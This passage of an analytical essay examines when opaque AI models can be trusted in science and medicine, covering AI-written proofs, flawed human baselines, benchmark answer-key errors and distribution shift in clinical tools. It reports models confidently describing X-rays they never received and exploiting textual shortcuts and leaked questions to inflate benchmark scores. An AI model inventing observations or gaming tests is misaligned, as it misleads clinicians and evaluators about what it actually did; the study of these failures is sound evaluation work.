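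John Zerilli and colleagues accuse critics of opaque models of a double standard, because human decision-makers are opaque as well. Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept a claim just because a colleague thought of it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she has to support it with experiments that others can examine, and they can ignore the dream. An opaque model's output may come with no such separate support. This answer is good for science but weaker for medicine, where a radiologist's trained impression that a shadow looks malignant often counts as a reason in itself. Koskinen limits her answer to science and accepts that in other areas people base decisions on judgements nobody can fully explain.

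Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google want to make the models themselves worthy of trust. Their paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), starts from Hardwig's point that everyone depends on experts, and they expect AI systems to increasingly take on the experts' role. They propose that these systems demonstrate competence, make it possible to prove them wrong, and behave as a conscientious inquirer would, with technical records of where information came from. They don't claim that the systems have beliefs or intentions as people do.

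These features would help, mainly by making answers easier for people to check, but they don't make the system answerable in Hardwig's sense. If a model invents a source, its developer can lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the model loses nothing. People who trust the model because of these safeguards are still trusting the company that built them and whoever inspects them.

### Discovery and justification

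Koskinen makes an exception for models that only suggest ideas, and she agrees with Duede on this. He uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A claim can have a strange or unreliable origin and still be well supported. If scientists use a network only for discovery and confirm its suggestion by other means, its opacity does not weaken their reasons for believing the result.

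The work on knots shows how completely the two can come apart. The network led the mathematicians to a conjecture that turned out to be false. They found knots that violated it, revised it, and proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of the kind they studied,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the algebraic property that the network had learned to predict, and slope, vol and inj are geometric quantities. The formula limits how far twice σ can be from the slope. The proof does not use the network, so a reader can check it without knowing that a network was involved.

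Duede's other example is about earthquake aftershocks. Geophysicists had a theory of where aftershocks occur, but its AUC was 0.583, not much better than guessing. Phoebe DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into a grid and trained a network to predict which cells would have an aftershock within a year of the main shock. The network's AUC was 0.85. They compared its map of probabilities with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities, including the largest change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. Duede argues that the improved theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one.

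The separation is less complete here than with the knots. The researchers chose the three quantities because they matched the network's predictions. If the network had learned some quirk of the earthquake records, the new theory could reflect it too, and testing the theory on the same records would not expose the mistake. To confirm the theory independently, scientists need data from earthquakes that were not used to train the network.

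### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to separate discovery from justification, because a written proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

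For those results, it hardly matters that nobody knows how the model found the proof, because the computer applies the same rules to every step, whoever or whatever wrote it. OpenAI had used this kind of checking more thoroughly in August, when it announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to Quartz (2026), all ten had complete Lean proofs.

The other manuscripts need human readers. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. The company revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

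A competent mathematician can check the proofs in these manuscripts even though the model is opaque, so in principle Koskinen's argument does not apply to them. But there are too many manuscripts for the people able to read them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean. Some are also hard to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A puzzled reader can ask a human author what a step means, and the author's reputation suffers if the proof is wrong. With these manuscripts, it may be that nobody has ever understood the argument. Until someone reads a proof carefully, mathematicians who use its result are relying on the model.

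A Lean check covers only what is written in Lean. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof along with its paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. Still, the computer's approval did not verify the paper's proof, and only a person who compared the two could discover the mismatch.

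A computer also can't tell from a valid proof whether the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a well-known list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, corrected him. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Checking the solutions in Lean could have confirmed that they were all correct, but not whether they had been published before.

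Sometimes outsiders can't even see the proof. In late October 2026, OpenAI said its model had settled part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. If it announces that it is convinced, everyone else will be in the position Hardwig described, with five named people to trust. Publication would let others check their work.

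### Independent methods in black hole imaging

Astronomers can check a result by comparing methods, though they have no equivalent of Lean. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. The telescopes collect so little of the incoming signal that many different images would fit the data. Computer programs fill the gaps using assumptions, for example that brightness changes smoothly. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, the team made images with several programs and varied the settings. The team trusts the ring in these images because it appeared consistently, but not the positions of the bright spots on it, which changed from one method to another.

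None of the programs behind the published images used machine learning, but Doboszewski and Elder see good reasons to add it. The telescope collects data faster than people can analyse them, and an image published in 2024 used observations from 2018. They would allow an opaque method if its training data covered a wide range of physical possibilities and if astronomers kept track of the biases it might introduce and had tested it on objects already studied in other ways. For other objects, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

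Such checks contributed to a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. More than 11,000 volunteers marked asteroid trails in the images, and a network learned from their work. It then flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder rightly count this as a successful use of an opaque method, but nearly a third of the network's finds did not pass the scientists' review, so the list of asteroids is trustworthy because of the network and the scientists together.

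Their conditions rule out relying on the 2023 image of the M87 black hole made by PRIMO, a machine-learning method. The image is about twice as sharp as the original but comes from the same observations. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images which fine details tend to accompany coarse ones, and used this to add details smaller than the telescope can detect. No other method can confirm those details. Agreement with the earlier images would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because PRIMO's developers used the earlier results when choosing the simulations. The developers did publish a blurred version that stays within the telescope's limits.

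PRIMO is not a neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder think its method is fairly transparent. They worry more about the simulations. None of the simulations that the telescope team tested for the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way matched all eleven observational requirements, and the team could not tell which assumption was at fault. A method that learned from those simulations could reproduce their mistakes, even if people could follow each of its steps.

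This partly answers Koskinen. Nobody has to take responsibility for each step inside a program if someone can take responsibility for the agreement between programs that are unlikely to make the same mistake. Her problem remains where there is only one method, or where the methods share data or assumptions.

### Acting before anyone can check

Astronomers have time to check their results. The team spent two years on its first image, and a mistake would have harmed few people. But a doctor or an emergency planner often has to act on a model's output before anyone can confirm it.

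The aftershock network's opacity did no harm when geophysicists used the network as a guide to a better theory, because they could take their time to test the theory. But its opacity would matter if officials used the same network to decide which families could go home the day after an earthquake, because only the aftershocks themselves would show whether the forecast was right.

Duede accepts this limit. He places high-stakes decisions such as diagnoses in the context of justification, and says that good results on held-out tests usually fall short of the standard scientific disciplines set there. That standard suits a theory of earthquakes better than a clinical decision. A doctor who rejects a network's answer because nobody has confirmed it must still decide what to do, and her own judgement may have less evidence behind it. If careful trials show that patients do better when doctors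 follow the network, the people who ran those trials can answer for that result, even though they can't answer for the reading of any one scan.

Hospitals can sometimes treat a network's diagnosis as a suggestion and check it. If a network flags a mole as possible melanoma, a surgeon can remove it and a pathologist can examine it. The network then only selects moles for a closer look, much as the asteroid network selected images for scientists to review. But when the network classifies a mole as harmless, the patient usually goes home and no pathologist examines the tissue. A second doctor could also look at every mole, but it takes experiments to learn how well such reviewers catch a model's errors. To find out how many cancers the network misses, someone has to follow the patients it cleared, and some of them will learn too late that they have cancer.

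## Whether beating people on a test shows that a model does the task better

A hospital may let a network judge moles harmless on its own because the network outscored dermatologists on a test. That is a good reason only if the test measured performance on the actual task and the comparison with the dermatologists was fair. Researchers have often claimed that a model beat people after testing very few people or testing them badly.

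### Who the people were

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers used in the 2010s to compare image classifiers. In its yearly competition, each photograph had one label from a list of 1,000 categories, including over 100 breeds of dog, and a classifier counted as right if any of its five guesses matched the label. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported how well two people did. One of them, Andrej Karpathy, practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of those wrong. The other labelled 258 and got 12% wrong.

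The 5.1% became the standard figure for human error. In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft announced a network with an error of 4.94%, in a paper whose title claimed that it surpassed human-level performance. But a lead of 0.16 points means little, because the human score was based on 1,500 photographs and, by Hoeffding's inequality, could be off by 3.5 points. The score also came from one well-practised person, and nobody knew how other people would do after as much practice.

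In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people to do the test and revised the answer key so that a photograph of a computer on a desk, for example, could have two right answers. Only the newest models matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects, which exclude living things, people scored about four percentage points higher than the best model. People did equally well on a newer set of photographs, but every model did worse. Networks have improved since then, but the 2015 claim that a model had beaten people seems to have been about five years premature.

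Tests of reading had a similar history. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of English tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, on which the models of the time trailed people by nearly 20 points. By 2023, people ranked eighth on its public leaderboard. They ranked 30th on SQuAD 2.0, a test with questions about Wikipedia articles. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores had come from:

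| Test | Questions that people answered | Pay per hour | Basis of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six SuperGLUE tasks | 100 per task | $23.75 | Majority of five workers |
| RTE (part of SuperGLUE) | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | Majority of five workers |
| MultiRC (part of SuperGLUE) | All 166 | Not reported | Majority of four native speakers |
| SQuAD 1.1 | All | $9 | One worker's answer, compared with the others' |
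| SQuAD 2.0 | All | $10.50 | Majority of about five workers |

*Human baselines, from Declerck and colleagues.*

On most of these tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that the models answered. For BoolQ, the yes-or-no task, they answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test. The best model scored 92.4% and people scored 89%, but with so few questions Hoeffding's margin on the human score is almost 14 points. The workers on SQuAD 1.1 were also in a hurry, since their instructions suggested doing five questions in two minutes. Their score dropped when two of them marked slightly different stretches of text, such as "in 1852" and "1852". On another SuperGLUE task, workers earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made people careless, which is plausible, although they had no better-paid group to compare.

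Some of these choices raised the human scores instead. For the six tasks in the first row, the organisers admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median in training. They also took the majority vote of five people as each answer, so the baseline measures a group's accuracy rather than one person's. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Declerck and colleagues accept that their evidence does not show that people are better than the models either.

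### Ordinary adults and experts

Even a well-run human baseline describes only the people who took part. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do everything the human mind can. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory and reasoning, and would measure what share of the sample a system outperforms on each. They would regard a system that scores above the median on all ten as matching the abilities of at least half the sample.

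A baseline of all adults is suitable for comparing a system with people in general. It is of little use to a hospital, because most adults cannot read an X-ray. Radiologists are far less than 1% of the population, so a system could read X-rays better than 99% of adults and still be worse than every radiologist.

Testing experts is not enough if the task is new to them. The 26 ophthalmologists who could not tell men's retinas from women's did much better after brief training, so a model that beat them before the training was beating people with no practice at the task. A hospital should compare a model with the people who would otherwise do the work, on work they regularly do.

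The experts also differ from one another. Suppose five radiologists score 78%, 82%, 85%, 88% and 93% on a test. A model that scores 86% beats their average of 85.2%, but a patient whose scan would have gone to either of the best two is worse off with the model. This is not visible in the average, so the individual scores are worth publishing.

Companies often leave out such details when they compare models with people. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite earlier findings that some companies claim a model is above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. Their reporting standard asks for a description of who the people were, how the company recruited them, how their test differed from the model's, and what the company did to get them to perform well. They wrote it for tests of dangerous knowledge about chemistry and biology, but a reader would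 want the same facts about a test of reading scans.

### When the answer key is wrong

Someone has to decide which answers are right before a test can be scored. Declerck and colleagues found clear mistakes in SuperGLUE's answer key. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, it is bad to wash your hair with it. Another question asks what affects the motion of an object. "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong, so anyone who understands the question will be marked wrong on one of them.

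A simple calculation shows how such mistakes distort a comparison. Suppose that every question has the answer yes or no, and that the labellers who wrote the key were right 90% of the time. Someone with a true accuracy of a takes the test, and their mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. They match the key when both are right, which happens with probability 0.9a, and when both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.1(1 − a). Their expected score is therefore

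0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a person as accurate as the labellers, whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, scores only 82%. A model can score more than 90% on a short test by luck, but if it keeps doing so over many questions, it must have learned to repeat some of the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers mistook sarcastic film reviews for praise, a model trained on their labels will probably do the same.

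| Who takes the test | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| A person as good as the labellers, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 90% |
| A model that repeats half of the labellers' mistakes and makes no others | 95% | 95% |
| A model that repeats all of the labellers' mistakes and makes no others | 90% | 100% |

*Invented example.*

The model in the last row is no more accurate than the person in the first row, but it scores 18 points higher. It also outscores the perfect model. When scores are low, errors in the answer key matter little because the differences between test-takers are much larger. These errors matter most near the top of the scale, where researchers usually announce that a model has outperformed people.

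Programming tests have this problem too, although a computer does the marking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults, each with tests that a repaired program must pass. OpenAI had software developers screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who repaired every fault correctly could therefore still fail about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so they might pass a faulty test by reproducing the particular solution it was written for. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

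### Limits on accuracy without a perfect key

Testers usually don't know how often their labellers were right, so they can't simply correct the scores. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to calculate limits on the true accuracy of both people and models when several people have labelled each item.

The limit for people comes from how often they agree. Two annotators who both give the right answer must agree with each other. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be their true accuracies. If one of them being right makes it no less likely that the other is right, then the chance that both are right is at least pᵢpⱼ, and they agree at least that often. This is a reasonable assumption, because some items are easy for everyone. Averaging over pairs of annotators and taking the square root gives

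average accuracy of the annotators ≤ √(average agreement between them)

In the invented example, two labellers who make independent mistakes agree on 82% of questions. The square root of 0.82 is 90.6%, just above their true accuracy of 90%. The strict form of the limit also counts each labeller as agreeing with themselves, which makes it looser when there are few labellers, so Xu and colleagues also calculate an approximate limit that leaves out these self-comparisons.

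A model's agreement with the key is a lower limit on its true accuracy, provided that when the key is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The perfect model in the example meets this condition, and its score of 90% is below its true accuracy of 100%. If a model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

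Xu and colleagues applied this to three language tests. Two involve rating how favourable a sentence from a film review is, one with two grades and the other with five. The third, SNLI, involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | Highest possible accuracy of the average annotator (strict limit) | Approximate limit | Best model's agreement with the key |
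|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

*From Xu and colleagues.*

They were over 99.9% confident that the best SNLI model outperformed the average annotator. For the two-grade reviews, their confidence was only 47% to 62%, depending on the method, largely because that test has 1,821 items, compared with 10,000 in SNLI. The five-grade result doesn't show whether the model outperformed the annotators, because its true accuracy could be well above 59.1% and theirs could be well below their upper limit.

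The condition on the model is the weak point. A model that repeats the labellers' mistakes gets credit for them, so its score overstates its accuracy, as in the last row of the invented example. Xu and colleagues found that the condition held on pictures of coloured shapes, where the right answer was known. But they trained their models on computer-generated pictures, apparently with the generator's own labels, so the models had no human mistakes to learn. Developers trained the SNLI models, however, on labels from the same kind of online workers who labelled the test.

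SNLI is a particular worry because, according to research that Declerck and colleagues review, workers who had to write contradictions for such tests often just added a negative word. Models could then do surprisingly well after reading only the second sentence of each pair. A model that relies on this habit will agree with the workers for reasons unrelated to whether one sentence contradicts the other. Xu and colleagues recommend checking their assumptions against a small set of labels known to be correct, and such a check seems essential for a model trained on the annotators' own labels.

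### Time, tools and software

People and models can answer the same questions under different conditions. Burnell and colleagues say both should have the same instructions, answer format and tools. This is hard to arrange because a modern model works inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The model's score depends partly on that harness.

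Suppose a model has to solve 100 puzzles that each take hundreds of steps. One harness shows it only the last few steps, so it loses track of what it has already tried and solves 60 puzzles. Another harness lets it keep notes, and it solves 95. If people solve 80, the model scores below them when it uses the first harness and above them when it uses the second, although the model itself is the same.

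Giving every model the same simple harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies, while a harness built for one model gives a better idea of what that model can do. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs its score with the harness they will have. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this has an odd consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

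Test conditions matter just as much for people. A radiologist normally has the patient's notes and earlier scans, can adjust the contrast, and can ask a colleague. If a test gives her a single compressed image and a list of four answers, her score may be a poor measure of how well she does at work.

### Answering questions about missing images

Even if the testers have chosen the right people, checked the answer key and made the conditions equal, a model may get its answers by a shortcut. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in tests of how well AI systems interpret images, mainly by leaving out the images.

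Asadi and colleagues at Stanford asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90% or more for most models. GPT-5 described the lungs in a nonexistent X-ray as clear. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, its answers included many urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and skin cancer. They call an invented image a mirage, and they found mirages less often in the companies' ordinary chat services than when they connected to the models directly.

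They then gave the models established tests with the images removed. Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual scores across six tests. These percentages look worse than they are, because Asadi and colleagues did not subtract what a model would get by guessing. On a test with yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its score by tossing a coin. The accuracies are easier to interpret:

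| Test | Model | With images | Without images | With images, on the "clean" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
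| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

*From Asadi and colleagues, with the middle column calculated from their counts of right answers.*

With four or five options per question, guessing would score 20% to 25%, so the models did find real clues in the text. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the three models, scored highest with images and lowest without them on every test, which suggests that it relied more on the images than the other two did.

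The last column shows the scores after the researchers removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of the questions. The scores fell, and the models' ranking changed on two of the tests. These scores do not measure how well the models see. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below what guessing would give, probably because the researchers kept only questions that the models had got wrong without the image. A model that gave the same answers again would fail nearly all of them. Asadi and colleagues say that the clean scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

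### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Their most important experiment used ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays. It has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions based on 160,000 X-ray studies. The group trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the public training questions, with the images removed, then tested it on questions that were not in its training data. It beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations described images it had never received, and were sometimes indistinguishable from the official ones.

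The experiment shows that a model can outscore radiologists on this test without receiving the X-rays, so such a score would not prove that a model given the X-rays had used them. Nor does it show that the text-only model is good at radiology, because without the image the model cannot distinguish two patients when the question and the options are the same. The comparison was also unfair to the radiologists, since the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and they had not.

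The usual protection of a held-out test didn't work here either. The text-only model answered new questions correctly because the people and programs that wrote them had followed the same patterns as in the training questions. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't remove patterns that run through the whole collection.

The experiment does not show that the leading models got their scores this way. Not all of those models had trained on ReXVQA's questions, and Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. They take this to mean that a model draws on hidden clues when it behaves as though it can see the image. They acknowledge that this is an inference, since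 they did not examine what happened inside the model.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of these clues. In VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the questions that ask how many objects there are is "2". Some questions in CV-Bench ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that include them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. A model that has learned these patterns can answer such questions without using the video or image.

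Brown and colleagues measure such clues by splitting a test into five parts, training a text-only model on four of them with the answers, and testing it on the fifth. They repeat this until the model has answered every part. The training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. It made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without images, probably by using general knowledge. A model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are can estimate the height of one in a picture without having learned anything about the test.

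### Stress tests on medical questions

Using general knowledge is sometimes legitimate. A doctor who hears about a fever and a productive cough will suspect pneumonia before she sees the X-ray. To find out whether a model also reads the X-ray, researchers can use stress tests, which remove or change part of the input. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft stress-tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question pairs a short case history with images.

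Removing the images from questions from JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, lowered GPT-5's score only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.9%. The clinicians who assessed the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues had judged that most of these questions could be answered from the text, so we learn more about the test than about the model from this result. GPT-5's score fell further on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, from 80.9% to 67.6%.

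Gu and colleagues then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image shown | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| Image shown, options reordered | 70.9% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
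| Image shown, all wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| No image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 33.7% | 3.4% |
| No image, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 0.6% |
| No image, all wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

*From Gu and colleagues. o3 and o4-mini are OpenAI models.*

Without the image, four of the models scored well above chance on questions they should not have been able to answer. GPT-4o scored almost nothing because it usually declined to answer, and the scoring counted that as failure. People would want a doctor to do the same if an X-ray failed to load.

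The last row helps explain how the other models got right answers. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the advantage disappeared, so the original wrong options must have been part of the clue. This is possibly because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right answer tends to have the most in common with the other options. Gu and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen the questions during training, since many are available online.

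The evidence from reordering the options is weaker. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy without the image dropped for all models, but o4-mini's stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 5.7 points, which is ten questions out of 175. With the image shown, four of the five models did slightly better after the reordering, so this test gives little reason to call them fragile.

Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers see this as a sign that the models had learned to pair particular images with particular answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. But GPT-5 must often have used the image, because it gave the new right answer about half the time. The text had not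 changed, so a model that ignored the image would have given its old answer and nearly always been wrong.

Gu and colleagues write that newer models do better even under these stricter conditions, which they say indicates real, if modest, gains. They also give each model a robustness score and describe a trend towards more brittleness. Both can be true, because the score is based largely on how far accuracy falls under stress, and a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7% when the images were swapped, yet GPT-5 was still ten points more accurate on the swapped images. For someone choosing a model, accuracy under difficult conditions matters more than the size of the drop.

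The stress tests show that shortcuts inflated the models' scores, but not that shortcuts explain the scores entirely. On the 175 questions that required an image, GPT-5 scored nearly 29 points higher with the image than without it. Doctors who take many multiple-choice exams also learn to eliminate unlikely options, but the tests had no human group, so they cannot show how doctors would have coped with the same changes.

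### What a sound comparison would need

If a hospital wants to know whether a network finds pneumonia on X-rays better than its radiologists do, it could check both against CT scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness. Other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays should not be the only standard, since a network can learn radiologists' mistakes. The radiologists tested should be the ones who normally do this work, with their usual time and patient records, and the network should run with the software the hospital would install.

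The network and the radiologists should read the same X-rays, because this makes small differences much easier to detect. Let b be the number of X-rays that only the network gets right and c the number that only the radiologists get right. If the two are equally good, the difference b − c will be within about 2√(b + c) of zero 95% of the time. Suppose the network gets 30 more right out of 1,000. If b is 60 and c is 30, the limit is 19, and the network's lead is unlikely to be luck. If b is 260 and c is 230, the limit is 44, and the same lead could easily be chance. The published scores for BoolQ are not enough for this calculation, because they do not show which questions each side got right.

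The testers should also run the network with blank images, and train a text-only model on any written information that comes with the X-rays. If either scores well above chance, the test contains clues that have nothing to do with the lungs. These checks take little computing time. Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. A score near chance with blank images would not rule out shortcuts inside the real images, such as the space above the shoulders that one Covid detector relied on. To find those, the testers would have to alter the images or use X-rays from several hospitals.

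Even a fair comparison between a model and people may not show how well they would work together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, observe that researchers usually consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They want tests of people and AI working together, and cite research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which choosing the most accurate model could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when that model would be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests for quick screening, and accept that a driverless car needs thorough testing on its own. If a hospital plans to have a radiologist read every X-ray alongside the network, it should compare radiologists who see the network's answers with radiologists who don't.

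## Whether a test score carries over to real use

If a network does better than a hospital's own radiologists in a fair comparison, the usual argument for relying on it depends on the assumptions that real use will resemble the test and that the network's errors will do no more harm than the radiologists' errors do. These assumptions have failed for systems that hospitals were already using, but they have held up in some careful trials, including a large one in breast screening.

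### Distribution shift

Distribution shift means that combinations of inputs and right answers occur at different rates in use than in the test. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when a clinic starts to see older patients. The relationship between inputs and answers can also change. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer predicted infection well. They also describe shifts caused by using the model, which they call performativity. If officials lift a lockdown because a model forecasts few infections, people will meet more often and the forecast may turn out wrong.

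In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that their neural networks for detecting Covid-19 relied partly on how patients were positioned. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the collections used in training, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. In the same year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers about detecting Covid-19 from X-rays and CT scans and judged none of the models ready for clinical use.

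Those detectors were mostly research projects, but hundreds of American hospitals had access to a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It came with medical records software from the company Epic, which reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Alerts in a random 18% of stays would have missed about 82% of them, so the model was only slightly better than chance. Only 12% of its alerts were right. Epic and Wong's team also defined sepsis differently, so differences between the patients may not explain the whole gap between their AUCs. The medical news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it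 on their own patients before using it.

Developers now test on outside data more often, but a model can pass such a test and still need adjusting when it goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google network on the mammograms of 115,973 British women screened in 2015 and 2016. Among women found to have cancer within 39 months, the network had flagged 54.1%, while the first person to read each mammogram had flagged 43.7%. The network also flagged slightly more women without cancer, 5.7% compared with 4.8%.

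In 2023, the group ran the network at 12 sites in London without letting it influence anyone's care. They had used the older data to set the threshold, the score above which the network recommends calling a woman back for more tests. At one screening service, the network would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. For the 3,678 women screened in this period, that is about 440 recalls instead of 175.

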